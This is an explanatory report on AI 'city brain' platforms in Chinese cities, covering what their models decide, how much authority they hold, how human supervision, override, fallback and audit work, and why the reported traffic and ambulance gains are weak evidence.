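# Oversight and failure handling for AI in city-brain control systems

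## What a city brain is and what its AI decides

A city brain is a municipal platform that pools data from cameras, road sensors and city agency records, and uses AI to recommend or carry out operational decisions across several departments. These decisions range from how long a traffic light stays green to which police officer goes to a crash. The name and the first such system come from Hangzhou, a city of about 12 million people in eastern China, which began building its city brain with the technology company Alibaba in 2016.

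Definitions of a city brain differ. Hangzhou's 2020 ordinance defines it as infrastructure made up of a central system, platforms, a "digital cockpit" and application scenarios, all resting on data, computing power and algorithms. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) reproduce this definition in *Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025*, a report for UN-Habitat. It does not specify what the algorithms may decide. In *One AI to rule them all*, the urban scholar Cugurullo (2021) instead calls a city brain an AI "capable of acting autonomously in urban environments" based on what its sensors detect. *City Brain, a New Architecture of Smart City* (2017) describes it in anatomical terms, with cloud computing as the central nervous system and networked sensors as the senses.

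Cugurullo describes the city-brain platform as modular, with Alibaba adding functions one after another, which fits the view of a city brain as infrastructure better than the view of it as a single artificial mind. A city brain contains many models, each with its own inputs and its own department. This matters for oversight because someone who pictures a single mind will look for a single off switch, whereas a city can stop one model while the others run.

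### From the camera to the street

*Software Platforms for Smart Cities* (2016), a survey of earlier systems, found that most platforms collected city data, managed it, processed it with models of the city, and shared it. A city brain also acts on the data. *City brain*, a paper by Alibaba's engineers, describes a chain from "cognition" through prediction and decision-making to "intervention".

The first version of Hangzhou's city brain drew on traffic cameras and on sensors in the traffic lights, according to *Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city* (Caprotti and Liu, 2020), a study based on interviews with company executives and officials. At a junction, the system counts the cars and logs whether each goes straight, left or right, as the Shanghai news outlet SHINE reported at the launch. These counts then go to the shared platform, which also receives data from other sources. Cugurullo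 mentions maps and weather forecasts, and Wang and colleagues report that the data systems of more than 50 departments feed the Hangzhou platform.

Models on the platform then estimate where congestion will form and calculate how long each light should stay green. The results appear on an operator's screen in a control room, which the ordinance calls the "cockpit". The operator is the person who receives the AI's output and can act on it.

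The last step is the order, which may go to a person or to a signal controller, the small computer in a roadside cabinet that switches the lamps. In Hangzhou, street maintenance orders go to people. *从“日行数万步”到机器人巡查 AI改写杭州城市管理模式* (任 and 葛, 2026), a December newspaper report, describes patrol vehicles, drones, fixed cameras and robots that look for problems such as damaged roads and dumped rubbish. Twenty types of algorithm sort the findings, which become work orders on one citywide platform.

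An error early in this chain carries through to the later steps. If a camera misses half the cars in a lane, the count is wrong, and so is the signal plan based on it. The operator's screen may well show the same wrong count.

### Hangzhou, Alibaba and the spread

Before 2016, Hangzhou's cameras recorded traffic while its lights followed preset programs. Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba's cloud-computing arm, liked to say that the greatest distance in the world was between the cameras and the lights. According to Caprotti and Liu, the city asked Alibaba for help with congestion in April 2016, and the trial officially began that October. Alibaba Cloud said the project was under the city government, involved 13 firms including itself, and had a pilot in Xiaoshan district. Wang is also the principal author of the UN-Habitat report, so its claims about the system's benefits call for more caution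 than its description of the system's parts.

Version 2.0 followed in 2018 and covered 420 square kilometres, 1,300 traffic lights (about a quarter of the junctions in three districts) and 3,500 cameras. By then the platform had also expanded into healthcare, tourism, environmental protection and police services, according to *Hangzhou issues first regulatory standard on City Brain system* (2019) on the city's own website, EHangzhou.

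Alibaba's system spread quickly to 15 more Chinese cities by the end of 2018, according to Caprotti and Liu's interviewees, and to Kuala Lumpur, its first customer outside China. The Malaysian project started with 382 camera feeds and 281 junctions, and its plans included links to emergency dispatch and ambulance calls, according to ITU's *Kuala Lumpur to build ‘City Brain’ with Alibaba Cloud*. The government of Zhejiang, Hangzhou's province, then set out to extend the system to the whole province, as China Daily's *Zhejiang to accelerate construction and application of City Brain system* reported. The term "city brain" now covers more than Alibaba's product. Trinity College Dublin's *New research outlines pitfalls of posthuman, AI governance* (2025) reports that over 500 Chinese cities are developing city brains, though "developing" could mean anything from a working signal system to a dashboard.

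On 31 March 2025 Hangzhou launched what it called City Brain 3.0, which added DeepSeek-R1, a large language model from a Chinese AI company. (Caprotti and Liu date a version 3.0 to June 2020.) Most of the uses listed in China Daily's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025) are enquiry services, such as a virtual police officer that guides residents through household registration. A monitor for geological surveys comes closer to operations, and had issued 2,434 risk alerts across 1,743 projects. In this report, an alert is a message from the AI telling a person that something may need action. The language model does not set traffic signals in any of the listed uses. In Beijing's Haidian district, language models are also used in policy-making.

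Cities elsewhere do the same jobs under other names, usually in separate buildings. Traffic management centres monitor the roads and adjust the signals. In North America, 911 centres take emergency calls and send crews. Real-time crime centres, common in US police forces, combine data from cameras, number-plate readers and gunshot sensors. A city brain is unusual because it runs these jobs on a shared platform. The decisions are much the same, so evidence from an American 911 centre or a European signal network is relevant to a Chinese city brain when the AI makes the same decision.

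### Three functions compared

The city-brain functions that matter most for safety and liberty are traffic signals, emergency dispatch and public-order alerts. They differ in ways that affect how anyone could oversee them.

| | Traffic signals | Emergency dispatch | Public-order alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | How long each direction gets green; whether to interrupt the sequence for an emergency vehicle | How urgent a call is, which crew goes and by what route | Whether a scene on camera is an incident, and who should respond |
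| **Time available** | Seconds to a couple of minutes | Seconds to a few minutes | Seconds for a fight, days for a fine |
| **Who suffers from a wrong one** | Drivers and pedestrians on the neglected approach; a patient in a stuck ambulance | The caller; also the next caller, if the nearest crew has left on a false errand | The person whom police wrongly stop or fine; the victim of an incident the AI misses |
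| **Can the city undo it?** | The plan, within a cycle or two; the delay, no | A crew can turn round, but the lost minutes may cost a life | A fine, yes; a stop or an arrest, only on paper |

Signal control and emergency dispatch work together in pre-emption, which interrupts the normal signal sequence to give an emergency vehicle a green light. Xiaoshan's traffic police ran more than 60 field tests in the months before China Daily's *Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (2018) appeared, and the city has reported large gains in response time. There is reason to tolerate some unnecessary pre-emptions, since each delays cross traffic by only a minute or so, while failing to give an ambulance a green light can seriously harm a patient.

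The trade-off is harder for public-order alerts. Caprotti and Liu report that the Hangzhou system recognises 12 types of incident, including jaywalking and hit-and-run, and flags more than 2,500 incidents a day with a reported accuracy of 95%. "Accuracy" could mean several things here. If it means precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be real incidents, then at least 125 alerts a day are false alarms. The figure would still not measure sensitivity, the share of real incidents that the system detects.

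Some of those errors can cost people money. A Hangzhou taxi driver told Caprotti and Liu that if a camera caught someone walking around the car at a certain point, the system could class the driver as rude to the passenger, with a penalty of three licence points and 100 yuan. The researchers interviewed only two drivers, and this is one driver's account, but the failure is plausible because the camera records a person's position and the system has to infer what it means.

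In Haidian, police go to places where the city brain predicts crime in the near future, according to Trinity College Dublin. Cugurullo, who led the research, points out that when the prediction is wrong, an innocent person becomes a target for a crime that never took place.

### How much the AI may do without a person

An AI in a city brain can hold one of three degrees of authority.

1. **The AI advises.** Nothing happens until a person accepts the recommendation.
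2. **The AI acts unless vetoed.** It announces what it will do, and the action goes ahead unless a person stops it in time.
3. **The AI acts alone.** The action takes effect at once. People may reverse it later or switch the system off, but they have no say beforehand.

*Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities* (Mushkani, 2025) uses a related scale with four tiers. In the lowest, "tool", the AI only supplies performance figures. An "assistant" proposes options, and a person selects from them. An "associate" carries out routine tasks while people handle exceptions. A "pioneer" explores new policies, and people review the strategic outcomes. The associate tier covers both the second and third degrees above. They are worth separating because an operator who has fifteen seconds to stop an ambulance from leaving can still prevent the dispatch,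 unlike one who learns of it afterward.

Traffic signals mostly operate at the third degree. In *当科学之夜遇上智能交通*, 翁 and 程 (2026) report that a traffic-technology manager told a Hangzhou audience that the lights now sense traffic flow and adjust their green times to it. Nobody could approve each change, because with 1,300 lights and an assumed cycle of 100 seconds, the system makes 13 signal decisions a second. Signals can also operate at the first degree if their plans change rarely. In Seattle, one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Google's Project Green Light analyses traffic data and suggests new timings, and the city's engineers decide whether to adopt them.

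Dispatch is harder to classify. Caprotti and Liu write that the Hangzhou system automatically sends traffic officers to incidents by smartphone, with no dispatch-centre operator in between. *Alibaba Cloud Launched ‘ET City Brain 2.0’ in Hangzhou*, published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, describes this more mildly, saying that over 200 officers receive real-time alerts. The AI is advising if the phone messages are information, but acting if they are orders, in which case only the officer can veto the decision, presumably by replying that they are busy. That would be a weak form of the second degree, since the officer sees one incident and a dispatcher sees the whole map. For ambulances and fire engines, the usual practice elsewhere is the first degree, in which software recommends a crew and a dispatcher sends it.

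Public-order alerts also belong, on paper, at the first degree. In Haidian, the city brain makes a prediction and police officers respond to it. But an officer can do little to check a prediction about a crime that has not happened, so the advice may work much like an instruction. If the account is right, the taxi driver's fine belongs at the third degree, with any correction coming afterwards.

虎嗅网's *AI城市治理加速从被动响应向主动治理转型* (2026), an article by the consultancy Roland Berger, recommends that cities match the AI's authority to the risk of each use and leave the final decision to people where the risk is high. Mushkani would start every system at the lower tiers and raise it step by step. Both are proposals rather than findings. They are easy to apply to a fine, where a reviewer can take a day, and to a routine signal change, where a mistake usually does little harm. Emergency dispatch is harder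 because the risk is high and a person has hardly any time to think.

### Supervision, override, fallback and audit at one junction

People often use the words for human control of AI as if they were interchangeable. An invented but ordinary failure pulls them apart.

An AI gives a side street ten seconds of green in each 100-second cycle at its junction with a main road. That is enough for four cars, but six arrive, so the queue grows by two cars a cycle. After an hour, or 36 cycles, 72 cars are waiting, and a driver who joins at the back waits half an hour. The camera covers only the first five cars, so the AI receives a count of five whether the queue is five cars or half a kilometre long. Traffic on the main road moves well, and the average speed for the district may have gone up.

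**Supervision** is watching an AI system while it runs, with the information and authority to step in. An operator whose screen only repeats the camera's count has the authority to step in but lacks the information. A second camera further back or a phone line for residents' complaints would provide that information.

**Override** means replacing, stopping or reversing an AI decision. The operator gives the side street 20 seconds, enough for about nine cars. The queue then shrinks by three cars a cycle and takes another 40 minutes to clear, so some of the harm remains even after a prompt override. The operator's change counts as an override only if the AI cannot recalculate and restore the ten seconds at the next cycle.

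**Fallback** is a simpler, previously tested mode that takes over when the AI fails or is stopped. At this junction, it could be a fixed timetable of green times that engineers calculated from past traffic counts. It would not start by itself here because the system would detect no fault while the camera is on, the data are arriving and the lights are changing. Somebody has to notice the queue and stop the AI first.

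An **audit** is an examination of a system against stated criteria by someone who does not run it. For example, an auditor might use independent queue counts from across the city to check that no driver waits more than three signal cycles, and find the same fault on forty side streets. This happens months later, too late to help the drivers who were in those queues, but it can show that the fault comes from camera placement, which an operator dealing with one complaint cannot show.

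**Assurance** is all the tests, documents, reviews and audits offered as grounds for trusting a system. For the signals, it might include the supplier's simulations, a record of engineers testing the fallback, and a period in shadow mode, when the AI ran on live data without controlling the signals so that engineers could compare its plans with the ones in use. None of this would cover the side street unless somebody had tested what the AI does when a queue runs past the edge of the picture.

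## What cities report about traffic and ambulance gains

Cities usually report the results of AI signal control as one number, the rise in average speed since the AI was introduced. Most of these numbers come from the city that runs the system or the company that built it. They are fair evidence that traffic sped up on the measured roads, but much weaker evidence that the AI caused it.

### Hangzhou's 15.3%

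The best-known figure is a 15.3% rise in average car speed at 128 Hangzhou junctions. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* attributes the rise to a year of AI control but gives no method or comparison group. The junctions are about a tenth of the 1,300 lights in version 2.0 of the system.

The same percentage appears elsewhere with a different meaning. According to Caprotti and Liu, Alibaba declared the platform a success as early as 2017, citing a 15.3% rise in average travel speeds, a 9.2% fall in the peak-hour congestion rate and about three minutes saved per journey. They add that the company judged success over days or weeks, which is hard to reconcile with Kazinform's full year. *Free Flowing*, a Beijing Review article (Li, 2019), applied the 15.3% to the "fluidity" of traffic at expressway entrances, where the AI controlled half the lights. It seems more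 likely that people kept reusing one early figure than that separate measurements produced the same number.

Hangzhou's place in national congestion rankings is the other popular measure. China Daily reported that the city fell from the top three in 2015 to 48th within a year of the pilot's launch, while Li puts it fifth in 2016 and 57th in 2018. A city can drop in such a ranking because congestion got worse elsewhere. Hangzhou also restricts driving by number plate, so the signals were not the only thing holding congestion down. Feng, Peng and Guo examine that policy zone by zone in *The Rationality Assessment and Optimization of the Graded Traffic Restricted Zone*.

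Wang and colleagues make a more modest claim, that Hangzhou's congestion index stayed largely unchanged while the number of registered cars grew by 65%. This implies that traffic would otherwise have got much worse. But they also argue that registered cars are a poor guide to traffic, since only about a tenth of them are on the road even at the peak. By that reasoning, a 65% increase in registered cars need not mean a similar increase in traffic.

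Academic papers on the Hangzhou system have begun to appear, including Guo, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Solutions for Urban Congestion*. Guo and Leong, in *Optimizing Urban Mobility in Hangzhou*, found that traffic efficiency improved in the pilot corridors, but they doubt that the gains would scale in every local context.

### A staged ambulance run

In a field test at 10:05 on 9 October 2018, an ambulance on standby in Xiaoshan district received a call about an emergency seven kilometres away. The platform compared possible routes and produced a traffic plan within a second. The ambulance passed 21 traffic lights and arrived in about 14 minutes. China Daily put the usual journey at nearly half an hour, so the average speed rose from about 15 km/h to about 30 km/h.

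The run is good evidence that the parts can work together on a real road, but not of how much patients gain. No second ambulance drove the same road under ordinary signals that morning, so the half-hour is an estimate of a typical trip. The crew was also expecting the call, and a police officer with 27 years' experience was directing the test from the command centre. A real call may come during a wet evening rush hour, when the cars ahead of the ambulance have no room to move aside, or at the same time as a call for a fire engine whose route crosses the ambulance's.

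The officer in charge called the results of Xiaoshan's 60-odd tests satisfactory, but a list of the journey times would have been more useful. China Daily also reported that the efficiency of emergency vehicles had risen by 50% and that the average mission had become seven minutes shorter. The average mission would previously have taken 21 minutes if "efficiency" means speed, or 14 minutes if it means that journey times halved. Li says Hangzhou's ambulances can get a patient to hospital in half the time the authorities require, which compares them with an official limit rather than with their own record before the AI.

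### Tongzhou, Shanghai and Nanchang

The fullest description of a deployed system comes from Tongzhou, the district that Beijing is developing as its subcentre. Zhang, An and colleagues wrote *Beijing’s autonomous intelligent signal light, China (People’s Republic of)* in 2026 for United for Smart Sustainable Cities (U4SSC), a United Nations initiative. Two of the four people who led the study work for Beijing city bodies.

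Tongzhou's old traffic lights ran on fixed timings, and each junction operated independently. Off-peak, the new system adjusts the lights at each junction to the traffic there. As the peak approaches, it links junctions into short "green waves", so that a driver who has stopped once gets through the next three or four lights. At the peak, it adjusts all the lights in the region together and diverts traffic at the region's edge.

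Zhang and colleagues report that average speed in the city rose by 15.6% and average travel time on main roads fell by 32.5%, using internet data and the city's own traffic equipment. They give no dates, sample size or comparison area. The two figures cannot come from the same trips, because a 15.6% rise in speed cuts travel time by only 13.5%, and a 32.5% cut requires a speed gain of about 48%. Main roads therefore probably improved far more than the rest of the network. They give no figure for side streets, where speeds may have risen little or fallen.

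The case study acknowledges that data collection could be more complete and accurate, and that the system could respond more flexibly to special situations. U4SSC's summary of the study adds that human oversight is still needed. These limits matter more to an overseer than the percentages do, since crashes, floods and broken cameras are all special situations. The case study includes no examples of failures or figures on how often they happened.

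Shanghai's figures are newer but equally brief. The Shanghai government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reports that police said in January 2026 that an AI model at 360 junctions had raised average speeds by 12.9%, and that they planned to extend it to 1,800 junctions by the end of October. The example they highlight is a junction near Changhai Hospital, where speed rose from 17.5 to 26.4 km/h. The AI identified the hospital's full car park as the main cause of the congestion, and the city then introduced a tidal lane, which changes direction with demand. The diagnosis may well have been valuable, but an extra lane in the busy direction speeds up traffic whoever proposes it, so the gain at this junction is weak evidence of how well the AI sets lights.

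Wang and colleagues compare traffic in Nanchang, a city of over five million people, in 2019 and 2022. Average speed rose from 31.9 to 38.0 km/h, although the city had 26.5% more cars and had lifted its number-plate restrictions on 29 December 2020. They credit the city brain and stress that the gain needed no new roads. However, Nanchang opened a 28-kilometre metro line three days before it lifted the restrictions and a longer one a year later, and China had Covid controls in 2022, so the city brain may not explain the whole gain.

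In *Subways and Road Congestion*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues studied 45 metro line openings in China using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in speed on nearby roads with the change on other roads over the same period. Rush-hour speed near a new line rose by about 4% in the first year, and by more on roads that had been congested. That is well short of Nanchang's 19%, so the metro alone probably does not explain Nanchang's result. However, a comparison of two years cannot separate the effects of the metro, the pandemic and the AI.

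### The 100-city estimate and results from elsewhere

Wang and colleagues also cite a study in *Nature Communications* for the claim that data-driven lights in China's 100 most congested cities cut peak travel times by 11%. That figure comes from simulations using map and traffic-speed data, not from measurements on the road (Critchley, 2025, *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions*). In the simulations, off-peak travel times fell by 8%. The study estimates the yearly cost of such lights at $1.48 billion and the benefit to society at $31.82 billion. These estimates are a reasonable basis for deciding whether to buy the lights, but they cannot confirm that installed lights work.

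Critchley mentions real pilots in Hangzhou and Nanchang, which cut trip delays by 15%. Delay is only the part of a trip lost to waiting and slow traffic. If eight minutes of a 20-minute trip are delay, a 15% cut saves 72 seconds, or 6% of the trip. Critchley also credits the reduction to simple algorithms such as Webster's method, a formula that traffic engineers have used since the 1950s. Some of the gains that cities attribute to AI may come from measuring traffic properly and recalculating signal timings.

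Older studies support that suspicion. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites delay reductions of nearly 10% from re-timing ordinary signals. According to the survey in *Urban Safety*, SCOOT, an adaptive system that long predates city brains, cut delay by an average of 12% against up-to-date fixed plans, which are harder to beat than outdated ones. Hangzhou and Tongzhou compared their AI with preset or fixed-time lights, and nobody has published how old those timings were.

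Surtrac, an adaptive system that began in Pittsburgh, has larger reported gains. *The Role of Intelligent Transportation Systems and Artificial Intelligence in Energy Efficiency* (2024) credits it with 25% less travel time and 40% less waiting. *Coping with Large Traffic Volumes in Schedule-Driven Traffic Signal Control* (2019) describes a tougher test, which compared an improved controller with the existing adaptive one at 23 Pittsburgh junctions. The old version ran for three evening peaks in July 2016 and the new one for three the following week. Queues were 15% shorter with the new version. However, the sample was small, and the queue lengths came from the junctions' own sensors, so the evaluation would miss any traffic the sensors missed.

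*A Causal Inference Approach to Eliminate the Impacts of Interfering Factors* (2023) evaluated a newly installed signal system by matching observations from the holiday season with the system on to otherwise similar ones without it. Westbound traffic went faster, but eastbound traffic went slower, which a single average for the road would have hidden. Mixed results like this are rare in this literature.

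### Why a before-and-after figure can mislead

Cities tend to install AI where congestion is worst, and that choice alone can produce an apparent gain. Suppose a city ranks its junctions by last month's delay and puts the AI in control of the worst hundred. Some are on the list because of roadworks or a burst water main, and their delays will fall next month with or without the AI. A gain at the chosen junctions is also weak evidence of how much the AI would help at the others, where there may be less delay to reduce.

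Displaced traffic is harder to spot because it can leave the measured area. For example, suppose 1,000 drivers each need 20 minutes to cross a district. If the AI holds 200 of them at the edge for 20 minutes, there are fewer cars inside, and everyone might cross in 16 minutes. The city can truthfully report that crossing times fell by 20%, but the average for all 1,000 drivers, including the wait at the edge, is still 20 minutes. Tongzhou diverts traffic at its edge during the peak, so its figures could include some of this effect.

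*Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) addresses this in simulation. Its main measure is the travel time of every vehicle due to depart, counted from its scheduled departure, so it includes time spent waiting to enter the network and vehicles that never get in. A city cannot observe every intended trip, but it can measure queues and journey times on the roads just outside the AI's area.

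### Switching the AI on and off at random

A stronger design is the switchback experiment, in which a computer randomly picks either the AI or a good fixed plan each morning for the whole district. After two months, the city compares about 30 days of each. New metro lines, school holidays and rain affect both about equally, and nobody can choose a quiet week for the AI.

Randomising junction by junction would be simpler but would give a less clear result, because junctions under AI control send traffic to neighbouring junctions that are not. Switching the whole district at once avoids most of this interference. Some effects still carry over between periods, such as a queue that forms under one plan and remains when the next begins. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) covers the mathematics of cases where a setting affects results for several later periods. For traffic signals,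 a simple solution is to switch at night, when queues are short.

The number of days matters a great deal. Suppose average peak speed varies by 8% from day to day for reasons unrelated to the signals. With three days of each setting, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 13% between them. With 30 days of each, that falls to about 4%, so a real gain of 15% would stand out.

*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) tested the switchback on computer networks, where data streams compete for capacity much as cars compete for road space. The researchers had two comparable links, so they could check each design against a simultaneous comparison. Alternating days gave accurate estimates. So did a plain before-and-after comparison, but the experiment lasted five days, and far more changes in a city over the three years of the Nanchang comparison. The researchers also ran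 both links without the treatment for a week to check for existing differences, which any city could do.

Few people would accept deciding at random which patients' ambulances get green lights. A city could instead introduce signal pre-emption district by district in random order and publish the times of all emergency runs, including those in districts that don't have it yet.

### What an overseer needs besides the average

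The published results for Hangzhou, Tongzhou, Shanghai and Nanchang omit the number of outages and overrides and the hours that junctions spent in fallback. An overseer would need this information even if the estimated speed gain were perfectly accurate. If operators took control every evening at six, they produced part of the reported gain, and a city that cut its control-room staff because of the figure would lose some of it. If the AI was down for ten days and the analysts excluded those days, the figure covers only the AI's performance when it is working.

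The reported figures also leave out pedestrians, whose waits don't affect average vehicle speed. A person who reaches a crossing at a random moment, with ten seconds of walking time in each 100-second cycle, waits about 40 seconds on average. Lengthening the cycle to 140 seconds without adding walking time can help cars through, but it raises that average wait to about 60 seconds.

Averages also hide bad days. Suppose a 20-minute commute drops to 18 minutes on 29 days of a month but takes an hour on the thirtieth, when a data feed fails and the lights lock into the wrong plan. The monthly average is 19.4 minutes, which the city could report as an improvement. The overseer needs a record of when the fault began, who noticed it, and how long the junctions took to reach fallback.

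## What fieldwork shows about the people behind the system

A city brain depends on officials who supply the data, workers who check in person what a camera has flagged, and leaders who watch the results on a wall screen. None of these people appear in its performance figures, but a few researchers have interviewed or visited them. The most important finding for oversight is that in Hangzhou, officials' promotions depend partly on the same data that a supervisor would need to spot the AI's mistakes.

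### Who the researchers could reach

*Urban management in authoritarian China* (Tsai, Lin and Wang, 2026) provides the closest look at Hangzhou's officials. Between June 2020 and May 2022, Tsai and colleagues interviewed ten grassroots officials and three scholars at official institutions. One author had taught in mainland China for years and knew some of the interviewees, which probably produced franker answers than an official tour would. Even so, many interviewees were reluctant to discuss social control, and Tsai and colleagues do not extend their conclusions beyond this one prosperous city. They also take some claims from the state press, including the hard-to-believe claim that Hangzhou needed 150,000 traffic police on duty every day before the city brain, or about one for every 80 residents.

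Marvin, While and colleagues (2022), in *Urban AI in China*, compared Hangzhou's city brain with an AI development zone in Shanghai. They made study visits in 2019, held five interviews and talked to six experts in other cities. They found that Hangzhou's project was commercial and Shanghai's was a state showcase, and concluded that neither social control nor the free market fully explains what the cities are doing. Liyanage (2025), in *Tyranny of City Brain*, takes a much darker view of city brains and cites a Chinese magazine that compared 50,000 cameras to 50,000 sleepless police officers. The comparison leaves out the people who have to act on what the cameras record. Marvin and colleagues think the important political question is when and in what circumstances those people should take part in the decision.

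Cugurullo and Xu (2025), in *When AIs become oracles*, examined the city brain in Beijing's Haidian district, which has about three million residents, over 14,000 cameras and over 20,000 environmental sensors. Xu, Cugurullo and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence in Anticipatory Urban Governance*, combined research on a Beijing project with a database of Chinese cities' policy texts on AI. Policy texts record what cities intend, which may differ from what their operators do. Based on the Beijing research, they describe city brains as joint products of companies and the state. Tsai and colleagues report that cities outsource the programming and maintenance, so an official who doubts an alert may have to ask a company to change the model.

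*Weaving the Net* (Zhao and Douglas-Jones, 2022) studies the workers who collect data for Shenzhen's "Smart Brain". Covid ruled out visits, so the researchers read policy papers, company websites and thousands of posts on workers' forums. The posts give a view that neither the city nor its suppliers arranged, although they warn about censorship and self-censorship.

All of these findings depend on the access researchers had. The photograph that Trinity College Dublin published with the Haidian research shows a city-brain dashboard in a public exhibition centre, where visitors see what the city has chosen to display. Researchers can learn more from interviews, for example that officials fear a bad score, but they cannot use them to establish whether 5% or 50% of alerts are false. Measuring that would require drawing a random sample of alerts and checking each one on the street.

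### From the camera to the score

A missing manhole cover is a simple example of how an alert becomes somebody's job. The steps below combine accounts from several cities, so any one city may not follow them all. The drawbacks of rejecting an alert are partly inferred.

1. A street camera films a dark circle in the road, and a model classifies it as a missing cover. No person has seen it yet, so nobody can object.
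2. An operator may check the picture, but this step does not always exist. According to Wang and colleagues, cameras in Beijing and Hangzhou detect missing covers and broken streetlights and dispatch the repair orders automatically. Where an operator does look first, rejecting the alert takes a moment. The risk is lopsided, though, because an operator who wrongly rejects a real hole may have to answer for an injury, while one who wrongly accepts a puddle has only wasted a colleague's time.
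3. The platform sends a work order to a department. The department can send it back if the cover belongs to someone else, such as a telephone company. That takes time and can look like shirking.
4. A field worker goes to the spot. This is the best place to reject a false alarm, because the worker can see the road from every side. It costs the worker an explanation, and possibly a mark against the team if the order stays open.
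5. Somebody records the order as closed. A supervisor could still refuse to accept a poor repair, but reopening the order makes the department look slower.
6. The record becomes part of the figures on which leaders judge the department. If the worker closed the order without comment, the figures no longer distinguish a puddle from a hole.

Shenzhen's grid data workers are the best-documented people in the fourth position. The city has 18,000 grids, each with 300 to 500 flats or about 1,000 people, plus the small businesses nearby. The national government's job description covers inspecting, verifying, reporting and dealing with problems in public facilities and the urban environment. One worker described the day on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. It starts with a team meeting at the community office. The worker, in a uniform that looks much like a police officer's, then walks the grid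 with a mobile device, knocking on doors and asking questions. Most of the work is registering residents and housing, and during the pandemic it also included taking temperatures and delivering food.

In 2020 the city had 16,000 of these workers, so if both figures are current, some cover more than one grid. A worker who keeps track of a thousand residents has good reason to handle a doubtful alert in the quickest way, which may be to accept it.

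Tsai and colleagues describe several kinds of alert in Hangzhou without mentioning any step at which someone can reject one. Traffic police used to attend every crash to work out who was at fault. Now cameras collect the vehicle details, and the platform calls out police and emergency services automatically, all within 20 seconds. On this account, the crew already on its way would be the first people who could discover a false alarm. Hangzhou may well have a rejection step that nobody mentioned to the researchers. An overseer should ask to see it and find out how often people use it.

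### What the scores reward

Hangzhou counts the data that each of its 101 departments and localities uploads, and includes the figures in officials' annual appraisals. If a department uploads too little, the mayor severely criticises its head, whose chances of promotion fall. The policy has a sensible purpose, because departments used to keep their data to themselves, but it also gives them a reason not to withdraw bad data. If the appraisal counts volume, a department lowers its own score by disconnecting a faulty camera, even though this improves the city's information.

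Scoring districts on finished work could do more damage. Suppose the platform sends a district 100 alerts, 30 of them false alarms. If the workers report honestly, they record 70 repairs and 30 rejections, and a score that counts only repairs gives the district 70%. A neighbouring district that receives the same mix and marks all 100 as fixed scores 100%. The neighbour's records also put the AI's precision at 100% instead of 70%. A supervisor who relies on the dashboard will praise the wrong district and miss the AI's errors.

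Tsai and colleagues do not report this trick, but it follows from a common kind of target. It differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, because these workers may know that the alert is wrong. Training them to be more sceptical would not help. It would help to count a documented rejection as a finished job and to have someone from outside the district re-inspect a random sample of closed orders.

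Appraisals also influence which of the AI's functions get attention. Social stability is a "hard target" for Chinese officials, one that counts heavily in their appraisals. Tsai and colleagues found that Hangzhou's officials use the city brain more readily for policing and disease control than for services such as welfare and schools. As evidence, they point out that policing has its own coordinating team, while everyday services share a general one. But they also list teams for tourism and environmental protection, so the evidence is mixed. If they are right, a fault in a policing model will probably get attention sooner than one in a model that checks school attendance.

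Pressure from above can also make people more careful. Hangzhou's platform monitors the electricity use of more than 350 elderly people who live alone and prompts social workers to visit if someone's use drops sharply. Tsai and colleagues suggest that officials take this seriously partly because a death through neglect could lead to protests. The incentive works well here because an unnecessary visit does little harm. But it doesn't help someone who falls while the heating stays on, because their electricity use doesn't drop sharply, so there is no alert for officials to be penalized for ignoring.

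Leaders use the same screens to watch their subordinates. Chen's *Across China, AI ‘city brains’ are changing how the government runs* describes a wall-sized display at the Linshu county headquarters, where the magistrate can view any of 10,838 surveillance cameras. Chen lists anti-corruption features among the benefits. A magistrate who can see a flooded road doesn't have to wait for a local official to admit the problem. The display is less useful for checking the AI if the magistrate takes every rejected alert as a sign that a department is lazy.

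The officials who can override the system have targets too. During the pandemic, Chinese cities gave residents a health code that showed their calculated risk of infection. In Hangzhou the code was linked to bus cards, and passengers rated high-risk could not board. In June 2022, a bank in Zhengzhou, Henan province, ran into trouble. Officials feared a rush of withdrawals and switched all its customers' codes to red, which meant they had to stay at home. They had replaced a health calculation with a decision about banking, and mass protests followed. A city therefore needs a record of who overrode the system and why, and someone outside the responsible department has to read it.

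### Whether anyone can contest a forecast

The Haidian research raises a different worry, about AI that influences policy before anything has happened. Cugurullo and Xu argue that policymakers use large language models to generate descriptions of the city's future, and then write policies to fit them. Because nobody can trace how the model arrived at its description, opponents cannot point to the faulty step and officials cannot properly explain the decision. As the models' role grows, citizens have less part in policymaking.

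Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to check. If police go to a street where the AI expects a crime and nothing happens, either the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented the crime. To tell which, a city would have to run the forecasts in shadow mode for a while, recording what happened without sending anyone.

Trinity College Dublin reports that the accuracy of Haidian's predictions varies from 60% to 90%, but does not explain how it was measured. Even 90% accuracy could mean many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 street corners will see a crime on a given night. A model that is right 90% of the time about both kinds of corner flags 18 of the 20, but also 98 of the 980 quiet ones, so only about one alert in six is correct.

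Of the two examples from Haidian, police dispatch is stronger evidence than flood protection that the policies are hard to contest. Flood forecasts lead the district to reinforce riverbanks and improve drainage. Engineers can compare these forecasts with rainfall records and river gauges, so they can dispute them even if they don't understand the model's reasoning. A police officer has no comparable record for a crime that hasn't happened yet. Both examples show forecasts leading to action, but neither includes a person who tried to challenge a forecast and failed, which would be the most direct evidence for the argument.

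It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from language models. The Haidian project began in 2019, well before cities started to adopt them. In China Daily's *AI helping Beijing become 'smarter'*, the head of Alibaba's city-brain lab described its core idea as using AI to mine the information a city accumulates every day. Some of the district's forecasts probably still come from older kinds of model, which can be just as hard to interpret. Cugurullo and Xu first published their study in 2024, so it cannot cover the DeepSeek model that Hangzhou added in 2025.

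The bank's customers in Zhengzhou could easily see that their red codes had nothing to do with infection, but the codes still restricted them. Their case suggests that an explanation helps a person only if some official has a duty to hear the person's objection and the power to act on it.

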